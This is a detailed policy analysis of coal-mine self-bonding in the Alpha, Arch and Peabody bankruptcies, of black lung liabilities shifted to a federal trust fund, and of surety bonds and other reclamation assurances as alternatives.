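Alpha Natural Resources accepted in its *Permitting and Reclamation Plan Settlement Agreement for the State of Illinois* (2016) that it had to reclaim its Illinois mine fully, however much it had paid into the accounts or posted in bonds. It also agreed that its new holding companies would pay no dividends until it had met its bonding and funding obligations. In return, Illinois released Alpha's shareholders, directors and officers from claims that had arisen before the plan took effect. The state also promised not to link them to those claims in the national database that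 regulators use to deny permits to violators.

### Could the government have got more from Alpha?

Government lawyer Alan Tenenbaum told the court that the plan was "a better outcome for reclamation and water treatment" than liquidation. He admitted that the environmental agencies had some concern about whether the plan would succeed in the long term.

The Sierra Club took this as evidence that self-bonding had limited the government's options. The United States could have blocked the lease transfers until the lenders funded all the reclamation. But if the plan had then collapsed and Alpha had liquidated, West Virginia would have been left with about $240 million of worthless promises. The group blamed the regulators who had accepted those promises years earlier, not the government's negotiators.

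This is a persuasive account of why West Virginia got less than Wyoming. The lenders wanted the Wyoming mines, so the government could make full bonds a condition of getting them. Nobody was competing for West Virginia's closed mines. However, if the plan had failed, the lenders would also have lost their chance to run the Wyoming mines as part of a new company, so the government may have been able to push them further. It is hard to say how far without the lenders' own estimate of what they would recover in a liquidation.

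The Sierra Club faced a similar choice in its own dispute with Alpha. An earlier Clean Water Act settlement required Alpha to install pollution controls costing up to $150 million. Alpha threatened to ask the bankruptcy court to release it from that duty, though the court might not have done so. In Alpha Natural Resources' *Settlement Agreement with Environmental Groups* (2016), the Sierra Club and its allies gave the company three more years to comply. Alpha pledged $7.5 million for reforestation and stream restoration and gave up a 53-million-ton coal reserve so that the coal would stay in the ground.

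Alpha left bankruptcy on 26 July 2016, and Contura agreed to provide $35 million in credit support through September 2018, according to Argus Media. The Wyoming self-bonds were replaced around October 2016.

Doubts about the plan soon proved justified. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *West Virginia Regulators, Alpha Settle Bankruptcy Suit* reports that in November Alpha revealed $100 million of expenses that the bankruptcy had not taken into account, and that West Virginia sued because it feared the company might fail. By then Alpha had posted nearly $140 million of bonds and collateral in the state. Bailey Glasser's *WVDEP and Alpha Natural Resources Reach $15 Million Settlement* (2016) valued the additional security at nearly $15 million. This included Alpha's headquarters, appraised at $6.3 million, so the state did eventually accept a small amount of the company's real estate as collateral,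 but only after the bankruptcy.

### Arch

Arch filed for bankruptcy on 11 January 2016, seeking to shed $4.5 billion of its roughly $6 billion of debt. Its self-bonds were in Wyoming. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Arch Coal Asks Bankruptcy Court to Ease Its Cleanup Costs*, Arch asked the court that day to set aside $75 million for future cleanup, while regulators expected to need roughly $450 million. Accounts of Arch's plan give a later, more precise figure of $485.5 million.

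According to Barba, Arch defended posting so little by telling the court that full assurance would use more than 80 percent of its available funds and leave it with "woefully insufficient liquidity". If Arch meant the whole $485.5 million, its available funds were at most about $600 million. A surety might have accepted collateral for only part of the bond, but it had good reason to ask a bankrupt coal company for the full amount.

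In February, Wyoming agreed to the $75 million, and Arch added $17 million for four inactive sites. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the $75 million came from a carve-out in Arch's bankruptcy financing. This put Wyoming in a stronger position than a superpriority claim ranking behind the lenders' collateral would have. According to Mining Technology, the agreement barred the state from taking adverse action against Arch over its reclamation bonds during the bankruptcy, but required Arch to submit new bonds for the rest when it left bankruptcy.

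News reports said the deal covered either 15 percent of Arch's obligations, counting only the $75 million, or 19 percent, counting the $17 million as well. NRDC's *Bankruptcies in Coal Country put Self-Bonding in Spotlight* used the higher figure and still called the deal a loss for taxpayers. It objected that Arch could continue mining without collateral for the full cost just when it was least likely to be able to pay.

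Environmental groups also feared that language in Arch's first reorganisation plan would let the company escape obligations under environmental law. Section 11.4 of the final plan ruled this out by stating that the reorganisation does not release or discharge environmental obligations. Earthjustice's *Environmental Groups Applaud Decision to Replace Self-Bonding With Stronger Protections* reports that lawsuits under the Clean Water Act and SMCRA that sought to stop or repair harm could also go ahead. *Apex Oil* might have required much of this anyway, but including it in the plan spared the groups from having to litigate the point.

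The plan also required Arch to replace all $485.5 million of its self-bonds promptly. In *Arch Coal Ends Self-Bonding, Agrees to Fund Future Mine Cleanups*, Rucinski (2016) presented this as one of the conditions for leaving bankruptcy. The court confirmed the plan in September, and Arch emerged on 5 October.

Eight months earlier, Arch had told the court that it could not afford full assurance. The reorganisation removed most of its debt, and Davis Polk, a law firm that advised Arch, reports that the company emerged from bankruptcy with a $326.5 million loan and an extended $200 million financing facility backed by customers' unpaid bills. Arch was probably right that it could not replace its self-bonds while bankrupt, and it eventually provided full bonds under its agreement with Wyoming, but the state could not be sure in February that the reorganisation would succeed.

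### Peabody

Peabody filed for bankruptcy on 13 April 2016. It had more than $1 billion of self-bonds, nearly three-quarters of it for three mines in Wyoming. The rest was in Illinois, Indiana and New Mexico, except for $27 million in Colorado that Peabody had just replaced.

Peabody's lenders expected the states to ask for some backing for its self-bonds. Of the company's $800 million in bankruptcy financing, $200 million was a "bonding accommodation facility", the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. In the summer of 2016, Peabody reached an interim agreement with three states, including Wyoming, which it promised $127 million.

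Sources disagree about how much this $127 million had to cover. The day after Peabody filed, the Associated Press (2016) put its Wyoming self-bonds at $728 million, while Squillace gave $790 million. The lower figure fits better with other evidence. The Wyoming Mining Association put Arch's and Peabody's combined self-bonds in the state at $1.2 billion, which leaves a little over $700 million for Peabody. Wyoming had also approved about $700 million of Peabody's self-bonds in 2015.

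The amount promised to Wyoming covered 17 percent of Peabody's $728 million in obligations there. At the same percentage for every state, the $200 million facility would have supported about $1.15 billion of self-bonds, close to Peabody's total. The states may therefore have divided the facility in proportion to their self-bonds, in which case the facility's size determined how much Wyoming was promised.

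Peabody's first reorganisation plan, filed in December 2016, did not explain how the company would cover future cleanup costs, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Peabody Energy Reorganization Plan Lacks Mine Cleanup Coverage Details*. Carbon Tracker, a research group that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, argued that regulators should require third-party bonds because Peabody's own projections showed it could afford them. The Sierra Club filed a limited objection to the plan. Its right to object rested partly on a claim, originally held by an Indiana hospital, that a Peabody subsidiary had not paid.

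Peabody announced on 6 March 2017 that it would use third-party bonds. It presented the change as a choice about how to finance the new company, and insisted that it still qualified for self-bonding and might return to it (Peabody Energy, 2017). No regulator had formally rejected its claim to qualify, and the switch left Peabody Investments' eligibility unresolved.

The same statement put the company's liability for final reclamation at its US mines at $471 million, less than half of what it had self-bonded. Accounting rules discount costs that fall far in the future, whereas a bond must cover what the regulator would have to pay if the company defaulted. A company's balance sheet can therefore make reclamation look much cheaper than it would be for a state that had to take over its mines.

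Jones Day (2017), which represented Peabody, reports that a global settlement resolved creditors' disputes over the company's value and how to divide it, and that Peabody also resolved its self-bonding obligations in Illinois, Indiana, New Mexico and Wyoming. Peabody left bankruptcy on 3 April 2017 after raising about $3.5 billion in debt and equity. It repaid its senior secured lenders' principal in full, in cash, with interest at the higher rate that applies after a default, according to Davis Polk's *Peabody Energy emergence from chapter 11 bankruptcy*.

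State data for 2017 are consistent with these accounts. GAO found that Illinois, Indiana and New Mexico held no self-bonds between March and August of that year. Wyoming's self-bonds had fallen from $2.25 billion in January 2016 to $426 million. This drop of about $1.8 billion is larger than the three companies' combined self-bonds in the state, so other changes must also have contributed. West Virginia still held $140 million in self-bonds, almost certainly Alpha's, because the state had described Alpha as the last coal company there to self-bond.

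### Wyoming's defence of its claims

Wyoming accepted priority for a similar share of the self-bonds in each bankruptcy.

| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Amount with priority | Share | Left without priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% | $350 million |
| Arch | $485.5 million | $75 million | 15% | $410.5 million |
| Peabody | $728 million | $127 million | 17% | $601 million |
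| Total | $1,624.5 million | $263 million | 16% | $1,361.5 million |

The table leaves out Arch's extra $17 million for inactive sites. Peabody's share would be 16 percent with Squillace's higher figure for the company. Squillace also gives Alpha's claim as $67 million, but GAO and Governor Mead's announcement both give $61 million.

Mead argued that the agreement with Alpha improved Wyoming's position on the first $61 million and let the state "retain the entire obligation", according to the text published by Vote Smart. On this view, the claim was the minimum the state could expect in a liquidation and did not reduce what Alpha owed. State officials also told the Associated Press that such agreements helped keep mines open and routine reclamation going.

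This defence is legally sound, because none of the agreements cancelled the duty to reclaim. Critics who said a company was paying 15 cents on the dollar confused the size of the priority claim with the size of the debt. But a company in liquidation could not have done the reclamation, and the other $1.36 billion would have ranked with its ordinary unsecured debts. The priority claims also might not have been paid in full unless the lenders had agreed to a carve-out, as Arch's lenders had.

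The state also would not necessarily have lost the whole $1.36 billion. The Powder River Basin mines were among the companies' most valuable assets, and a buyer would have needed permits and bonds to operate them. The state's loss would have depended on how many mines were sold, and in a worse slump few might have been.

Squillace objected that SMCRA did not allow states to accept less than the full cost, and he questioned whether a bankruptcy court could override the law's specific requirements. In his view, a working mine had to post a full bond or close. If a full bond was financially impossible, the government could require faster reclamation as a condition of further mining.

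Faster reclamation would have had an advantage over a superpriority claim, because it would have reduced the unfinished work whether or not the companies survived. But it would have used cash the companies needed for restructuring, and crews can't fill a pit while they are still digging coal from it. The agreements with Wyoming could still have set faster schedules for land the companies had already finished mining.

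## Who bore the cost afterwards

The public did not have to pay to reclaim the Wyoming mines that Alpha, Arch and Peabody had self-bonded, because bonds from other companies or pledged assets replaced the self-bonds. But taxpayers did become responsible for part of what Alpha owed in benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease. Alpha had insured itself against that cost, and its bankruptcy moved an estimated $494 million of it to a federal trust fund.

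### The "no default" argument

In March 2018, GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding. Luke Popovich, a spokesman for the industry group National Mining Association, told Courthouse News that GAO had not named any self-bonded company that defaulted and left its land unreclaimed.

American coal production fell from about 1 billion tons in 2014 to 728 million in 2016, the lowest since 1978, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020). During this slump, three of the largest self-bonded companies went bankrupt within nine months, but their Wyoming mines still ended up with full bonds. By 2017, self-bonds had fallen from $3.86 billion to $1.2 billion, out of $10.2 billion in financial assurances that regulators held for coal mines. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* attributed the decline to bankrupt companies having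 to replace their self-bonds before they could go back into business.

GAO counted more than 450 forfeited bonds, and 13 of 25 states reported at least one, which shows that coal companies do abandon mines. But the count ended in June 2016, before a court had confirmed a reorganisation plan for any of the three companies, so it could not show who bore the cost after their bankruptcies.

The survival of Alpha, Arch and Peabody is weak evidence that self-bonding is safe. Suppose each company has a one-in-three chance of leaving the state with a loss in a slump like this one. If the companies' fates are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that all three avoid a loss. If they all depend on the same coal market and succeed or fail together, that chance is 67 percent. Regulators can therefore learn little more from three companies surviving one slump than from one company surviving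 it.

The argument is also based only on what happened, not on the risk that the state took. During the bankruptcies, Wyoming held about $1.36 billion of self-bonds without priority, though not all at the same time. If liquidation had a 10 percent chance of happening and would have cost the state half of that sum, the expected loss was $68 million. A surety would have charged for that risk, but Wyoming did not. McKim wrote in *U.S. Government Accountability Office Recommends Eliminating Self-Bonding*, a report for Wyoming Public Media, that the cleanup bill "nearly fell on taxpayer shoulders".

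### The recovery in coal prices

Critics can reply that the states were lucky that coal prices recovered and sureties were willing to write new bonds. The timing supports this argument more clearly for Peabody than for Alpha or Arch.

The price of metallurgical coal rose sharply in 2016 after China limited the days its mines could operate. The benchmark contract price for Australian coal rose from $81 a tonne in the first quarter of 2016 to $92.50 in the third, $200 in the fourth and $285 in the first quarter of 2017. Natural gas also became more expensive, which helped power-station coal compete, but the price of Powder River Basin coal rose only a few dollars a ton. The recovery in metallurgical coal strengthened the finances of the Wyoming mines' owners, whose debt from that business had put the mines' reclamation at risk.

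Arch agreed to replace its self-bonds in February 2016, well before the contract price jumped. Contura, the company created by Alpha's lenders, accepted full bonding in Wyoming by early July, when the price was only 14 percent higher than at the start of the year. Neither company was responding to a boom that had already happened. But the price had more than doubled by the time the new bonds were in place, around October, so sureties were dealing with customers whose prospects had improved.

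Peabody did not commit to third-party bonds until March 2017. By then it could raise money from investors who had seen the price of metallurgical coal more than triple. Its case fits the critics' account best, though Carbon Tracker had argued, based on Peabody's own projections, that the company could already afford the bonds.

All three companies also shed debt in bankruptcy, at the expense of their creditors and old shareholders, which left the reorganised companies better able to pay for reclamation. Creditors had to believe that a company with less debt was worth keeping in business. If coal prices had stayed at their early 2016 level, more creditors might have preferred liquidation.

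The evidence on the cost of surety bonds comes mostly from after the recovery. Climate Home News reported in March 2018 that the Western Organization of Resource Councils found surety bonds available at relatively low prices. The group also said the companies still self-bonding had good credit ratings and could afford surety bonds. But GAO found that regulators had trouble replacing self-bonds once a company no longer qualified. Both findings are plausible because a surety can offer good terms to a healthy company and refuse a failing one.

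The Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2023), a proposed rule on another coal liability, estimated surety premiums at 2 to 12 percent of the amount secured. At those rates, covering the three companies' $1.62 billion of Wyoming self-bonds would have cost roughly $32 million to $195 million. The upper end may be too high for mine reclamation, because black lung claims can continue for decades. The estimate also excludes any collateral a surety might demand, which could be a larger obstacle than the premium for a company short of cash.

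### Belle Ayr and Eagle Butte after Alpha

In December 2017, Contura sold Alpha's former Wyoming mines, Belle Ayr and Eagle Butte, to Blackjewel, a private company that also mined in Appalachia. Blackjewel took over the operations, but Wyoming still had to approve the transfer of the mining permits.

Blackjewel filed for bankruptcy on 1 July 2019, less than 19 months later. It ran out of money almost immediately and closed its mines, putting about 1,700 people out of work, roughly a third of them in Wyoming. The state had not yet approved the permit transfer, so Contura was still legally responsible for reclaiming land Blackjewel had been mining. Contura's surety bonds, worth about $237 million, were still in place.

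Contura first tried to buy the mines back, but the federal government objected over royalties that Blackjewel had not paid. Contura then arranged for another company, Eagle Specialty Materials, to take the mines, and paid it about $90 million. Eagle Specialty Materials took over the reclamation obligations, replaced Contura's bonds, and reopened the mines in October 2019.

The lenders who created Contura had chosen these mines in 2016 as some of Alpha's best assets. Three years later, Contura paid a buyer $90 million to take responsibility for them. That was more than a third of the value of the bonds it wanted to be released from.

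The state was protected mainly because Contura, a solvent company, was still responsible for the permits. No surety had to pay, because Contura could meet its obligations and had strong reasons to find a new operator. A self-bond from Contura might have produced the same result, so the episode does not prove that surety bonds work. The surety bonds would have mattered if Contura had failed too.

The public still lost money in other ways. Blackjewel owed Campbell County, where the mines are, tens of millions of dollars in taxes, and some of its workers waited months for wages. Its Appalachian sites were harder to sell, and regulators and sureties had to deal with many that no buyer wanted.

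The new operator, Eagle Specialty Materials, was not obviously a safer company. Its affiliate FM Coal, an Alabama company, went bankrupt in 2020, although the Wyoming mines were not part of that case. The replacement bonds mattered more than the change of owner, because the mines could keep passing to weaker companies before most of the reclamation was done.

### The closed mines in Appalachia

The reorganised Alpha had kept many Appalachian mines that had no coal left to sell. In late 2017 it transferred most of them to Lexington Coal, another private company, along with money to reclaim them. A year later, what remained of Alpha merged with Contura, and in 2021 the combined company renamed itself Alpha Metallurgical Resources.

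The merger brought some of Alpha's profitable mines and remaining obligations back together, but many of the closed sites now belonged to a separate company, Lexington. It was unlikely to earn enough from them to pay for work that cost more than the money it had received. Environmental groups later sued Lexington over selenium pollution from mines in West Virginia and won. Selenium, an element that mining can release from rock, can deform and kill fish, and polluted water may need treatment for decades.

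Popovich's argument does not settle who will ultimately pay for these sites. A company can avoid defaulting for years while its pollution continues and the final cost remains uncertain. If it then fails, it will no longer be paying, and the state will have to use the remaining bonds and, in West Virginia, a bond pool financed by other coal operators, so taxpayers would not necessarily pay first.

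### How black lung costs reached the public

Alpha also owed money to people who had worked in its mines. Breathing coal dust can cause black lung disease, which in its advanced form can lead to respiratory failure and death. Under federal law, the last company to employ a miner disabled by it for at least a year generally has to pay for the miner's cash benefits and medical care. In 2019 the maximum cash benefit ranged from about $670 a month for a miner with no dependents to $1,340 for one with three or more. Medical care cost another $8,225 a year per miner on average.

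A coal company must either buy insurance for black lung benefits or get the Labor Department's permission to self-insure. A self-insured company promises to pay future claims from its own funds, as a self-bonded company promises to pay for reclamation. If no responsible company can pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund does.

The Labor Department required collateral, but usually only enough for three to fifteen years of payments on claims it had already awarded. The department left out future claims, although black lung can appear many years after a miner was exposed to dust. Larger companies generally posted collateral for fewer years of payments than smaller ones because the department treated their size as evidence that they could pay. GAO found that the department did not regularly review whether a company's collateral was still adequate.

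Three self-insured companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016 passed liabilities to the fund:

| Company | Collateral at bankruptcy | Estimated liability passed to the fund | Collateral as a share of that liability | Estimated beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $12 million | $494 million | 2.4% | 1,839 |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 0.3% | 490 |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 6.5% | 993 |
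| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million | 3.2% | 3,322 |

Alpha's collateral was a much smaller share of its liability than the 15 percent for which Wyoming got priority. The collateral and the $7.4 million that the Labor Department received from Alpha's bankruptcy together came to less than 4 percent of the estimated liability.

The $865 million is an estimate of the benefits the fund will pay over decades. In June 2019 the department's estimate for the same three companies was $313 million to $325 million. The estimate had risen by January 2020 because the department was awarding benefits more often, medical costs were growing faster, and the department had changed the interest rates it used to value future payments. The earlier estimate had also left out Patriot's future claims. The government could not tell how much Alpha's promise was worth until several years after the company had stopped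 being responsible for part of it.

A tax on coal finances the fund, so surviving coal companies pay some of the cost. But the tax has rarely raised enough, and the fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, including $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2019. GAO expected taxpayers to end up repaying the debt. Additional claims therefore increase public borrowing unless Congress raises the tax or coal sales recover.

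GAO identified eight large coal bankruptcies from those years. Six of the companies were self-insured, and three of those passed costs to the fund. Neither of the two with commercial insurance did. Eight cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the two groups differed because an insurer must by law keep paying benefits after the coal company it covers goes bankrupt.

Commercial insurance is not an easy solution for every company. Insurers told GAO that miners can file claims long after leaving a job, can refile them indefinitely and may benefit from later changes in the law. One insurance official said the business carried much risk and little profit.

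### Why Alpha's two promises ended differently

Alpha's bankruptcy allows a comparison between two promises by the same company in the same slump.

| | Wyoming reclamation | Black lung liability passed to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $411 million | $494 million |
| Collateral before bankruptcy | None | $12 million |
| Government's position in bankruptcy | $61 million superpriority claim, the rest unsecured | General unsecured claim |
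| Result | Contura provided full bonds | Trust fund took over the liability |

The self-bonds were replaced even though they had less collateral than the miners' benefits. The most important difference was that the government could keep Contura from mining in Wyoming, which required permits, bonds and federal coal leases. The miners had already done their work, so their benefit claims gave the government no similar control over assets the lenders wanted.

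The Labor Department had some influence because it decided whether Alpha could continue to self-insure. Under the settlement, Alpha kept some liabilities, the fund took on others, and the department agreed to let the company self-insure again after bankruptcy. A refusal might have forced Alpha to buy insurance, but it might also have made the reorganisation harder and put payment of the liabilities it kept at risk.

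The legal form of the two duties also mattered, because a regulator can order a surviving company to do reclamation work, whereas black lung benefits are payments of money. When a company did not keep responsibility for the benefits, the Labor Department sought a general unsecured claim for their estimated value. It recovered very little from such claims, including only about $400,000 from James River's bankruptcy.

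But the law did not make this outcome inevitable. Arch, Peabody and Walter Energy were also self-insured, but their bankruptcies passed no liabilities to the fund because a reorganised company or a buyer assumed them. Arch and Peabody stayed largely intact, while Alpha's lenders took its most profitable mines and left it with many of its old obligations.

The trust fund may also have made it easier for Alpha to shed its obligation to pay benefits. Because the fund would pay sick miners if Alpha did not, the parties could settle without choosing between saving the company and supporting the miners. This spread the cost across coal companies and taxpayers who had no part in negotiating the plan.

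### Later rules for self-insurers

In 2019 the Labor Department began asking self-insured companies for actuarial estimates of the cost of their current and future claims. It also scored each company's solvency, profitability and risk of default. Companies with better scores could post collateral for a smaller share of their liability.

This fixed the omission of future claims but again depended on predicting which companies would fail. In its 2023 proposal, the Department of Labor reported that the financial measures had not consistently identified companies at risk. Staff also had to review each company's finances every quarter. The department proposed to stop scoring companies and require all of them to post security worth 120 percent of their estimated liability, with the extra 20 percent as a margin in case claims cost more than expected.

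The final rule, the Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2024), reduced the requirement to 100 percent. If the department's range of 2 to 12 percent is an annual rate, premiums on a full surety bond for a liability of Alpha's size would be about $10 million to $59 million a year. That is a substantial cost for a coal company, but it pays for a risk that the trust fund previously bore with almost no compensation.

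The department may never have enforced the new requirement. In November 2025, two House Democrats, Scott and Omar, asked it to explain reports that it was not doing so. In a follow-up letter, Scott and Omar (2026) complained that the department had not answered their questions and had only pointed to its plan to explore alternatives.

Those alternatives appeared in the Department of Labor's proposed rule of 30 July 2026, *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026). The proposal would bring back financial scores and let the highest-scoring companies secure as little as 10 percent of their liability, according to *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026), a statement from the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center. Companies would have up to three years to post their initial security, up from one year under the 2024 rule.

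A company with Alpha's $494 million liability could therefore post about $49 million if it received the best score. That is four times what Alpha had posted, but leaves about $445 million unsecured. The lower requirement would save a strong company most of the cost of a full bond, and the department could demand more if the company's score fell. The Law Center objected that this might be when the company was least able to find the money. Wyoming had the same problem with Alpha's self-bonds in 2015.

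Allowing three years to post security creates a similar risk. Carter cites the early failures of Blackjewel and FM Coal to show why companies might never post later instalments. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring first-time self-insurers to post the full required amount before they receive permission. But the score sets that amount, which may be much less than the liability, and existing self-insurers could still fail during the three years.

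The rule will affect at least one company that kept its promises after 2016. Arch has since merged with Consol Energy, and both relied heavily on self-insurance for black lung, according to NKyTribune's *New rule cracks down on coal companies' abandonment of black lung liabilities*. Because Arch survived its bankruptcy, the fund did not have to take over its benefits, but a later bankruptcy could still shift them to the fund.

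The public comment period on the proposal closed on 28 September 2026. The department had not issued a final rule by early October, so the 2024 requirement for full security remained formally in place.

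## Surety bonds, collateral and bond pools as alternatives

By mid-2017, after the three bankruptcies, surety companies guaranteed $1.64 billion of the $2.07 billion that Wyoming held for reclamation. GAO's national count for 2017 shows that most other states already relied on surety bonds.

| Type of assurance | Amount held | Share of total | States holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bonds | $7.8 billion | 76% | 24 |
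| Collateral bonds | $1.2 billion | 12% | 20 |
| Self-bonds | $1.2 billion | 12% | 8 |
| Total | $10.2 billion | 100% | |

Texas alone held about four-fifths of the collateral bonds. Almost everywhere else, a company that did not self-bond bought a surety bond.

### How a surety bond works

A surety bond is closer to a loan than to an insurance policy. The mine operator must repay whatever the surety pays out, so the surety expects to lose nothing, according to *Reclamation Bonds* (Early, Gorton and colleagues, 2022), a guide by lawyers for the surety industry. An insurer, by contrast, expects to pay some claims and can't recover the money from its customer.

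The surety therefore studies the operator much as a bank would, and it studies the mine too. It prefers a mine with at least 10 to 15 years of coal left. It checks whether customers have signed long-term contracts, what it costs to transport the coal and whether the site is likely to pollute water. It also asks for the company's forecasts, loan terms and debt maturity dates. OSMRE's financial test for self-bonding requires almost none of this information.

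A surety's risk also depends on when the operator reclaims the land. Some operators fill and grade as they mine, while others leave most of the work until the coal is gone. Those who wait are a much worse risk because they must pay for most of the reclamation after the mine has stopped earning money.

According to Insurance Journal, the surety industry's trade association said in 2015 that coal companies paid annual premiums of 1 to 2 percent of the reclamation amount. A $400 million bond would cost $4 million to $8 million a year. A struggling company might also have to pledge a large share of the bond amount as collateral.

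Sureties want collateral because an operator's promise to repay them is worth little once the operator is bankrupt. Many agreements let the surety demand cash when it expects a claim, but Early and colleagues warn that the operator may have none left by the time the trouble is obvious. Even if the operator pays, a bankruptcy court may make the surety return money it received shortly before the filing. The surety therefore has to act while the company still looks fairly healthy.

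An early demand for collateral can protect the surety but harm the operator, since it takes cash from a business that may soon need it. The regulator is still better off than with a self-bond, because the surety remains liable on its existing bonds whether or not it gets the collateral.

Courts have sometimes kept surety bonds in force for a reorganised company even when the surety had no meaningful chance of recovering money from it, as in *Falcon V*, an oil and gas bankruptcy. Such decisions make bonds more reliable for regulators, but they also give sureties a reason to demand more collateral at the outset.

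### Paying or doing the work

If the operator defaults, the regulator notifies both the operator and the surety that it intends to forfeit the bond, and explains how they can avoid forfeiture. A surety that has not monitored the operator may first learn of the violations from this notice. The surety can then pay the bond amount or, if the regulator agrees, finish the reclamation itself. It has 30 days to appeal a forfeiture under SMCRA, and loses much of its bargaining power if it misses the deadline.

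The surety compares the cost of the remaining work with the amount of the bond and has a financial reason to choose the smaller. If it has guaranteed $400 million and a contractor will finish the site for $300 million, the surety saves $100 million by hiring the contractor. If the work will cost $500 million, the surety does better to pay the $400 million and leave the regulator to find the other $100 million.

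A surety that does the reclamation work itself also risks becoming liable for pollution under the Clean Water Act or other environmental laws if it takes control of a polluting site. Early and colleagues think careful investigation and a well-drafted agreement can avoid most of this risk, but it is another reason for a surety to prefer paying out the bond.

### Letters of credit and cash

With a letter of credit, the regulator depends on a bank instead of a surety. The bank pays on demand and does not have the option of doing the reclamation itself. It normally counts the letter against the operator's credit limit, so a company that posts a $400 million letter may lose $400 million of borrowing capacity. The operator's bankruptcy does not release the bank from its obligation to pay.

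Cash is safer still, because the regulator doesn't depend on another company staying solvent. But it is expensive for the operator, which can't use the money for years. If the operator deposits $400 million at 3 percent when it could earn 8 percent by investing in its business, it gives up $20 million a year. That is at least two and a half times the surety premium, not counting the cost of any collateral the surety requires.

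### Comparing the instruments

Suppose an operator has a $400 million self-bond and a 5 percent chance of defaulting. If the regulator recovers 15 percent of the bond after a default, about the share for which Wyoming obtained priority, $340 million remains unpaid. Multiplying that by the 5 percent chance of default gives an expected shortfall of $17 million.

A surety bond that covers the full cost of the work leaves a shortfall only if both the coal company and the surety fail. The table assumes that a failed surety pays nothing. It also shows what happens if the work costs $500 million but the bond is still $400 million.

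| Instrument | Expected shortfall if work costs $400 million | Expected shortfall if work costs $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Self-bond recovering 15% | $17 million | $22 million |
| Surety that fails in 30% of defaults | $6 million | $11 million |
| Surety that fails in 4% of defaults | $0.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Cash | None | $5 million |

The 4 percent figure applies to a large surety with many kinds of customers. The 30 percent figure applies to one whose customers are mostly coal companies, because a slump that ruins one operator may ruin several others and exhaust the surety's money. Even with this weaker surety, the expected shortfall is about a third of the shortfall under a self-bond. The surety would have to fail in 85 percent of defaults for the two shortfalls to be equal.

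The best argument for letting strong companies self-bond is that, when default is very unlikely, surety premiums can exceed the expected loss they prevent. In this comparison, replacing the self-bond with the safer surety bond saves the state an expected $16.2 million. If the 5 percent is the chance of default in a single year, that saving is at least twice the annual premium. If it is the chance over ten years, the operator pays $40 million to $80 million in premiums, which is more than the state saves. The state may still want the bond because it would struggle to find $340 million at short notice, a difficulty the expected saving does not reflect.

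Losses also cluster, which averages don't show. Suppose a surety has guaranteed $2 billion of reclamation and has $200 million available for claims. In an ordinary year, operators responsible for 5 percent of the bonds by value default, and the surety pays the $100 million in full. In a slump, operators responsible for 20 percent default, and the surety can pay only half of the $400 million it owes, leaving several states to compete for the same $200 million.

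### The sureties that coal depends on

Some coal sureties failed in the 1980s. GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining* (1989) covers Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. The number of sureties writing reclamation bonds fell from 46 in 1982 to 26 in 1986. Six sureties became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, and mine operators had to replace about 1,300 bonds worth about $50 million.

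More recent surety failures have been small. By May 2017 Alabama had collected $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds from a failed surety, or about 17 percent, close to the self-bond recovery in the example. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond. In earlier work on environmental cleanup, GAO nevertheless rated the financial risk of surety bonds as low to moderate and that of self-bonds as relatively high.

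Since then, the greater worry has been the concentration of coal bonds among few insurers. Liberty Mutual, Zurich and other large insurers restricted new coal business, partly because of climate change and partly because coal bonds are onerous. After its ownership changed in 2017, Indemnity National, a small specialist near Nashville, filled much of the gap. *The Tiny Insurance Company Standing Between Taxpayers and a Costly Coal Industry* (2022), a Bloomberg News and NPR investigation published in Insurance Journal, found that the company guaranteed at least $2 billion of coal reclamation, almost a fifth of the national total. Its share was 67 percent in West Virginia and more than 40 percent in Kentucky. In Virginia it was 45 percent in 2022, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* (2024).

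Many of Indemnity National's customers were weak. West Virginia's legislative auditor found that all but six of the coal companies in the state with at least $4 million of Indemnity National bonds had been through bankruptcy. A past bankruptcy does not prove that a company will fail again, since bankruptcy can remove the debts that caused the trouble. But a surety with these customers and little other business is close to the 30 percent case in the example.

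One of the customers, ERP Environmental Fund, almost tested this in 2020. ERP owned dozens of closed mines, many from Patriot Coal's bankruptcy, and no productive ones. It ran out of money that March, laid off its staff and abandoned its sites. West Virginia estimated that cleaning them up would cost more than $230 million, while ERP's bonds from Indemnity National totaled about $125 million, according to Mining Connection's *Surface Mining*.

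West Virginia could have forfeited ERP's bonds, but instead it asked a court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company's property. A senior regulator told the judge that letting ERP go bankrupt meant "potentially bankrupting the Defendant's principal surety". The Sierra Club's *West Virginia Admits Its Coal Mine Reclamation Bonding System* treated the filing as an admission that a single operator's liquidation could bankrupt a surety and exhaust the state's reclamation fund.

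David Wiley, who runs Indemnity National's parent company, disputes this. He told the reporters that reserves, collateral from operators and reinsurance (cover that an insurer buys for its own losses) would have kept the insurer solvent. The published figures are not enough to tell whether he is right. The insurer earned $17.1 million in 2021 on $61.6 million of gross premiums, and a full claim on ERP's bonds would have equalled about two years of those premiums. It is unknown how much of the claim the insurer could have recovered from collateral and reinsurance.

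By late 2022 the surety had cut its exposure to ERP's bonds by 43 percent. It did some of the reclamation, but much of the reduction came from transferring mines to other operators, chiefly Blackhawk Mining. This spared the surety a large payment and may have spared the state a larger one. Someone still has to reclaim the transferred mines.

One surety backed two-thirds of West Virginia's bonds, and the state feared that collecting on a single coal company's bonds would ruin that surety, much as Wyoming had feared that demanding a bond would ruin Alpha. A surety bond is worth less if the regulator is afraid to collect on it. West Virginia University has suggested limiting how much of the state's reclamation any one surety can guarantee. This would reduce the state's dependence on a single surety, but only if others were willing to take the business.

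### West Virginia's bond pool

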